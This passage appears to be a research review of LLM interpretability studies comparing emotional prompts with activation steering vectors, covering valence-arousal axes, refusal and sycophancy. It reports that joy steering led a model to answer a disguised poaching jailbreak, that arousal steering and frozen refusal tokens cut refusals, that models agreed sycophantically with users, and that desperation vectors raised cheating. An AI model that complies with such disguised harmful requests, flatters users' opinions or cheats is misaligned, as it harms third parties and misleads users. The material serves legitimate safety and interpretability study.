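In one example, they gave an image model photographs with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and used maps to move its activations towards those for "How many people are in this image?" Without a map, the model answered "Paris". With the shift, it gave a number. The correct number depended on the image, but the model answered "two" for almost every photograph. With the rigid map, its answers matched the target for five of the seven photographs shown.

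They tested emotion, among other subjects, using 1,920 short stories, 30 for each combination of eight emotions and eight topics. They changed the question in the prompt from "What topic is this text about?" to "What emotion does this text express?" In Llama 3 8B, maps fitted to a reworded version of the emotion question worked about as well for the original wording, except in the earliest layers. So the maps captured more than the words of one question.

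However, these prompts ask about an emotion rather than try to induce one. The right answer differs from story to story, so we would expect a constant shift to be insufficient. A constant shift should work better for a prompt like "Answer as someone furious", which asks for the same tone whatever the user's question. Wang and colleagues' success with constant vectors in Llama fits this, but in Qwen their sadness circuit worked much better after bad news than after good. Fitting the five maps between calm and angry versions of the same prompts would show how much of an emotional prompt's effect the best constant vector could reproduce.

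### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

Even where the activations differ, prompts and vectors might affect behaviour in a similar way. The belief model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, in which steering shifts the starting odds and the prompt adds evidence, also specifies how much each contributes. With *N* examples in the prompt and a steering strength of *m*, the full formula is

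log odds = *b* + *am* + *γNᵏ*

The number *b* sets the odds without steering or examples, *a* measures how effective the vector is, and *γ* measures the strength of the evidence. The exponent *k* is less than 1, so each example adds less than the one before. When the log odds are 0, the model is equally likely to give either answer.

The formula predicts that steering and examples add up in log odds but not in percentages. Take invented values of *b* = −4, *a* = 2, *γ* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, and compare no steering with a strength of 1:

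| Examples in the prompt | Without steering (per cent) | With steering (per cent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 50 | 38 |
| 16 | 50 | 88 | 38 |
| 36 | 88 | 98 | 10 |

The vector adds 2 to the log odds in every row, but its effect in percentage points varies almost fourfold. With the vector, reaching 50 per cent takes 4 examples instead of 16. Near 50 per cent, a small change in either the prompt or the steering can produce a large change in behaviour.

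On this formula, a desperation vector could increase cheating by 38 percentage points after a stressful prompt but by only 10 after a calm one, even if stress had not made the model more sensitive to the vector. A better sign of a shared mechanism would be a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects, measured in log odds. This could happen if the prompt had already pushed a shared desperation representation close to its limit, so the vector could increase it only slightly.

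The researchers tested the formula with up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. Llama 3.1 8B had to say whether it would make a given statement. "No" was the matching answer for half the statements, so just favouring "Yes" would not be enough to match the persona. The formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour.

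The fit held only for moderate steering. At large strengths, answers drifted towards 50 per cent, even after many examples. When the researchers calculated the steering vector with an example already in the prompt, its cosine similarity with the original vector dropped sharply. The new vector also had a weaker effect, even after they adjusted both vectors to the same length. These last two results are harder to reconcile with the idea that examples and steering simply push in the same direction, and the researchers do not have an explanation for them.

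The formula has not been comparably tested with emotional prompts, since the paper mentions happiness only as an illustration. Examples of how to answer are also a special kind of prompt, because each one demonstrates the behaviour that the researchers measure, while a user's angry message does not show the model how to reply angrily. Repeated failure is a closer parallel to these examples, because activation along Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' "task badness" vector also levelled off as failures accumulated. But they measured activations, and the formula describes behaviour.

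### Do prompts and vectors have the same side effects?

Researchers can tune a vector's strength until replies sound as angry as prompted ones, so a similar tone may be weak evidence about the mechanism. Side effects that nobody tuned for are better evidence. If an instruction to be joyful and a joy vector act on the same representation, both should also change how the model handles dangerous requests or private data.

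*Psychological Steering in LLMs* provides some evidence, mainly from Llama 3.1 8B. It first compares three signs of success: whether the model's writing conveyed the intended emotion, whether the model chose that emotion from a list when asked about its current state, and how fluent the text was. The table shows a simple prompt and three vector settings:

| Method | Emotion in writing (per cent) | Emotion chosen from list (per cent) | Fluency (1–5) |
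|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 74.6 | 100 | 4.9 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17 | 74.5 | 98.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at every layer | 72.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Stronger vector at every layer | 92.4 | 33.8 | 2.4 |

The prompt and the two-layer vector gave very similar results on the first two measures. The weaker all-layer vector produced almost the same amount of emotion in the writing but hardly ever led the model to choose that emotion from the list. The choice of layers may not be the only reason, because the two vectors also came from different datasets. The prompt's perfect score is also easy to achieve, since the model can pick the emotion named in the instruction. Even so, two interventions that produce nearly the same amount of emotional writing can differ greatly on another measure.

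The researchers then tested models steered towards joy and anger for safety, honesty, fairness, ethics and privacy. Joy made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a forbidden request. In one example, a user asked where protected species live in order to poach them, and told the model not to use the word "the". The unsteered model and the one steered towards anger refused, but the one steered towards joy cheerfully listed animals and places. Joy increased this vulnerability under both prompting and vector steering. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that a happiness direction made a model comply with harmful requests.

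This is among the better evidence that instructions and vectors have a common effect beyond tone, but the opening words of the reply could explain it. A cheerful opening such as "I'd be happy to" makes it less natural for a refusal to follow, whether a prompt or a vector produced the opening. Starting every reply with the same neutral words would remove this influence. If joy still reduced refusals by similar amounts under both methods, the case for a shared internal representation would be much stronger.

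Both methods also lowered scores on explicit ethics, where the model chooses what to do in a moral dilemma. Scoring problems may partly explain this. The researchers report that their language model judges struggled with highly emotional answers, and that automatic scripts could misread an answer when the model added an outburst to a simple choice. Two methods that make replies equally emotional could therefore lose points for the same reason, even if they work differently inside the model.

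Anger vectors made the model somewhat better at protecting private information, a less expected benefit that the researchers attribute to shorter replies and more refusals. In one example, an outsider asked for a person's phone password. The unsteered model and the one steered toward joy gave it, while the one steered toward anger refused and swore at the outsider.

The effect of an emotion on fairness depended on whether a prompt or a vector was used. This counts against treating a prompt and a vector for the same emotion as interchangeable, but it does not show that they share no representation. The prompt also assigns the model a role, and the vector may contain other information from the texts used to build it. Strength could matter too, because a vector that matches a prompt's strength on emotional writing may be stronger or weaker than the prompt at the tokens where the model makes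 a biased choice.

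## Valence and arousal: could the overlap lie in the vocabulary?

A joyful prompt and a joy vector could have the same side effects simply because they put the same words into the reply. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose that emotional prompts and emotion vectors in general change behaviour by shifting a model's activations along two dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). In their account, which they call lexical mediation, the shift makes words such as "can't" or "here" more or less likely, and those words steer the rest of the reply towards refusing or helping.

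On this account, prompts and vectors still share something inside the model, because both act on valence and arousal. A more sceptical version is that they change unrelated things inside the model that happen to favour the same words. Showing that vocabulary contributes to the overlap doesn't tell us which version is right.

### Finding two axes in 27 emotion vectors

Sun and colleagues used short texts that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token and subtracted the neutral average. They also asked the model to rate the name of each emotion from −1 to 1 for valence and for arousal. Llama 3.1 8B rated joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, anger −0.67 and 0.87, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

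They then looked for directions in the activations that match these ratings. Principal component analysis subtracts the average of the 27 vectors and finds the direction along which they differ most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. This gives each emotion a short list of coordinates, *z*₁ to *zₖ*. Ridge regression looks for weights that turn the coordinates into a rating:

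predicted valence = *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + … + *βₖzₖ*

It chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + *λ*(*β*₁² + *β*₂² + … + *βₖ*²)

The second term penalises large weights, so the result depends less on the quirks of a few emotions. The valence axis is the sum of the component directions, each multiplied by its weight. Sun and colleagues found the arousal axis in the same way and made the two axes perpendicular.

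In Llama, positions along the axes correlated with the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These figures are inflated because they come from the same 27 emotions the researchers used to fit the axes. Sofroniew and colleagues found similar dimensions in Claude without fitting them to ratings, and the one for arousal correlated at 0.66 with human judgements.

In a harder test, Sun and colleagues ran Llama on 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal, and measured each word's position along the two axes. These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the arousal ratings. The researchers suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words lack.

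They also steered Llama along each axis while it answered 130 neutral prompts, such as "Describe someone opening a letter." A separate model scored the replies for valence and arousal from 1 to 5. At the highest strength, steering along the valence axis raised the valence score by 0.75 in one direction and lowered it by 0.73 in the other. Steering towards higher arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, but steering towards pleasant valence raised it by almost as much (0.49). The arousal axis may therefore partly represent something else, such as readiness to engage with a request.

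### Refusal and sycophancy

The arousal axis nevertheless had the clearest effects on behaviour. Raising arousal made Llama refuse fewer requests, and lowering it made Llama refuse more, including harmless ones. Valence had less consistent effects, and random directions had almost none. Arousal steering had the same kind of effect in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but it had to be about seven times as strong to produce a comparable change.

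The researchers report sycophancy figures only for Llama. They used multiple-choice questions in which a user first states an opinion. On political questions, Llama chose the user's answer 78 per cent of the time without steering, 61 per cent when steered towards lower arousal and 84 per cent when steered towards higher arousal. On philosophical questions, agreement stayed between 65 and 71 per cent.

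Steering towards unpleasant valence lowered agreement on the political questions to 47 per cent. If those questions had two options, guessing would produce about the same rate, so the steering may have disrupted the model rather than made it more independent. On a third set of questions, steering valence in either direction reduced agreement, which also looks like disruption.

### Evidence from words and neurons

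To test lexical mediation, Sun and colleagues identified 21 tokens that are much more common in refusals than in helpful replies, or the reverse. "I can't" appeared in 77 per cent of Llama's refusals and in none of its helpful replies. When they raised arousal, refusal tokens became less likely at the start of the reply, and the refusal rate fell correspondingly. But this would happen under almost any explanation, because a model that is already going to help will also begin its reply with different words.

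A better test interferes with the words themselves. The researchers recorded the scores of the 21 tokens at the first position of the reply, then held them at those values for the rest of it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama refused:

| Steering | Normal scores | Frozen scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 26.0 |
| Towards lower arousal | 90.0 | 44.0 |

Freezing 21 random tokens changed nothing. Without the 21 selected tokens, the refusal rate collapsed, but the effect of steering grew from 3.5 to 18 percentage points, and from 0.34 to 0.80 in log odds. Sun and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the selected tokens, but also that the effect of steering collapses without them, which these results contradict.

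The larger gap doesn't rule out lexical mediation either. If the steered run used its own first-position scores, as the description suggests, those scores already included the effect of steering on the words. Freezing the steered run's tokens at the *unsteered* scores would remove that effect. The 21 random tokens are also a weak control because a model rarely uses them. Freezing them changes little, whereas freezing "I" at a high score could disrupt a whole reply. Common words unrelated to refusal would make a fairer comparison.

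Sun and colleagues also examined how the model turns its final activations into words. Each token has an output vector, and the dot product of that vector with an axis measures how much a step along the axis directly raises the token's score. Refusal tokens averaged −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while helpful tokens averaged 0.012 and about 0. Both differences are in the direction expected under lexical mediation, but the valence difference is about three times as large. If steering worked mainly by raising these scores directly, valence should control refusal better than arousal does, but the experiments found the opposite.

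The evidence from neurons is similar. The 50 neurons that most strongly promote refusal tokens tend to point towards low arousal, as lexical mediation predicts, but such neurons contribute only a little to refusal. Switching off these 50 reduced refusal by about 2 per cent, and switching off 500 reduced it by about 5 per cent, whereas switching off random neurons changed it by at most 0.5 per cent.

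Whole emotion vectors are a bigger problem for the theory. Joy and excitement are pleasant and high in arousal, so adding either should make Llama refuse less. But all six emotion vectors tested, including these two, made it refuse more, so valence and arousal alone don't predict what an emotion vector will do. One possible reason is that the neutral baseline leaves a shared emotional component in every vector. The two axes lack this component because the analysis first subtracts the average of the 27 vectors. Sun and colleagues accept that steering may also work in ways they did not measure, such as by affecting attention or planning.

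### Fifteen pieces of bad news

Most of this evidence comes from steering. The test of emotional prompts put 15 short sentences, such as "Your friend Bob is sick" and "Your life is in a mess", before the requests. All 15 moved Llama's activations towards unpleasant valence and low arousal. The largest shift was −0.11 for valence and −0.07 for arousal, and it came with a 30 per cent increase in refusals.

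This is useful evidence that prompts and vectors move the model along the same axes and change refusal in the same direction. But for emotional prompts, the researchers measured only the shift along those axes and the refusal rate. They did not measure the odds of refusal tokens, freeze any scores or switch off neurons, so the claim that emotional prompts work through words is an extrapolation from the steering experiments.

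The sentences were also all negative, so they can't show whether an exciting prompt reduces refusals as higher arousal does. They also carry information about the user, and more caution is reasonable when a risky request comes from someone who is "isolated and without help". To test whether the internal shift alone can explain the refusals, researchers could remove the sentence, add −0.11 and −0.07 along the two axes, and check whether refusals still rise by 30 per cent.

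### Choices without emotional words

If steering works only through emotional or refusal-related words, it should not affect a choice between neutrally named options when the model writes nothing before choosing. The sycophancy results count against this version of the vocabulary explanation because option letters have no emotional meaning. The experiment in which Claude's preferences changed when researchers steered only the descriptions of activities also counts against it.

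Berg and Kaiser provide the strongest evidence, because their two zones had meaningless names and the visible text was identical in every condition. Steering could still have made one zone's name more likely, whatever the question. To check this, they asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*. The effect reversed in every model that had shown one with the original question, so the vector had changed how the model valued the zone, not just how likely it was to write the name. The effect was present even when the earlier turns contained only the zone's name and an empty reply. Directions for other contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, had smaller effects.

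A vector can also promote emotional words as a by-product, without those words causing its other effects. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses an experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov in which a small model learned to move through a text maze with good and bad tiles. The researchers derived a direction from rewarded and punished moves, not from emotional text. Steering along it changed how often the model backtracked and made negative words more likely. Williams argues that such results do not distinguish something like pleasure or displeasure from a preference or a value judgement.

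Evidence from emotional prompts gives the vocabulary account more support. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had models imagine a happy, sad, angry or anxious scene without naming the emotion. The models then played a card game with four decks, two of which pay more per draw but lose money in the long run. People's moods affect how they play this game, but the scenes had no consistent effect on choices across four models and three agent designs.

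The exceptions went in opposite directions. After an angry scene, the simplest Qwen 2.5 7B agent settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, while the simplest GPT-OSS-20B agent settled later. The lack of a general effect is weak evidence that prompted emotion changes only words, because the scene appeared once, before up to 100 rounds of play, and Ho and colleagues did not check whether it still affected the activations when the model chose.

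### E-STEER and performance on unemotional tasks

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered models during logic, mathematics and programming tasks. Their method, E-STEER, adds dominance, or how much in control someone feels, to valence and arousal. It works on sparse autoencoder features at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. To find features for each dimension, the researchers compared prompts with the same task but different emotion labels and kept the features that changed most consistently. Steering strengthens or weakens a set of these features and adds the resulting change to the model's activations.

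Moderate steering improved performance on several tasks, and extreme steering usually harmed it. On logic questions, mildly pleasant valence raised accuracy from 57.5 to 60.7 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 54.5 to 57.1 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. An agent that planned its work, checked the plan and carried it out succeeded most often with slightly unpleasant valence, and with slightly raised arousal and dominance. Choosing the best of several settings exaggerates such gains. Steering with random features had much less effect, so general disruption probably doesn't fully explain the harm at the extremes.

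These results seem to conflict with lexical mediation. Sun, Yan and colleagues found that moderate arousal steering changed Llama's mathematics score by less than one point, and attributed this to the emotionally neutral words used in mathematics. The two studies used different models and steering methods, so both results could be right. E-STEER's results also don't exclude an effect of vocabulary, because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Pleasant valence made Qwen about 33 per cent more likely than unpleasant valence to give a readable answer within the length limit, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from how the model wrote.

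The study includes one direct comparison with emotional prompts. The researchers had the model continue short stories with particular target levels of each dimension, set either by E-STEER or by a prompt. They then measured how well the emotion in the text correlated with the target:

| Method | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-STEER | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Prompt | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

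E-STEER gave finer control than prompting, especially over dominance. But the program that scored the texts looks up their words in a list of emotional ratings, so this is largely a comparison of vocabulary. The researchers did not compare the activations, or test whether prompts had the same effects on reasoning and planning as steering.

### Separating words from earlier processing

An experiment could separate the two explanations by combining steering at different depths with a choice that needs no emotional words. The model would read a calm or desperate message and immediately choose between two tasks by letter. Half the trials would swap the letters, and in half the model would pick the task to avoid, so a bias toward answering "A" would cancel out.

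The researchers would then replace the desperate message with the calm one and add a desperation vector at the strength the desperate message had produced. They would add it at a middle layer in some trials, and in others after the last layer, where it can only change the scores of the next token. If only the middle-layer vector changed which task the model chose, the effect would have to come from processing before the final choice of words. Removing the same component at the middle layer when the model is given the desperate message would show whether the prompt works the same way.

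Studies of other behaviours suggest that the effect of steering depends on the layer where the vector is added. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a vector at layer 4 made a Llama model name countries' capitals with 88 per cent accuracy. Vectors for other tasks also worked well, although converting them directly into words gave mostly nonsense. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering at most layers of Llama 3.1 8B shifts the final activations in similar ways, while steering at the last layer shifts them differently.

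Researchers could also split the emotion vector into a part that directly promotes emotional words and a remainder. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) does this for vectors that make a model choose a particular software tool. The part that promoted the first token of the tool's name had only 7 to 17 per cent of the vector's length, but without it the vector was much less effective at the last layer. Removing the emotional-word part at a middle layer would not rule out a vocabulary effect, because later layers could recreate that part.

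For refusal or cheating, where the model writes a longer reply, researchers could run two copies of the model on the same growing text, one with the emotional prompt or vector and one without. At each step, they would take the probabilities of emotional and refusal-related words from the unaffected copy, then divide the remaining probability among all other words in the proportions given by the affected copy. If the behaviour still changed, the listed words could not fully explain the change. Synonyms missing from the list could still produce the effect, so researchers would need to repeat the test with longer lists and see whether the change in behaviour shrank.
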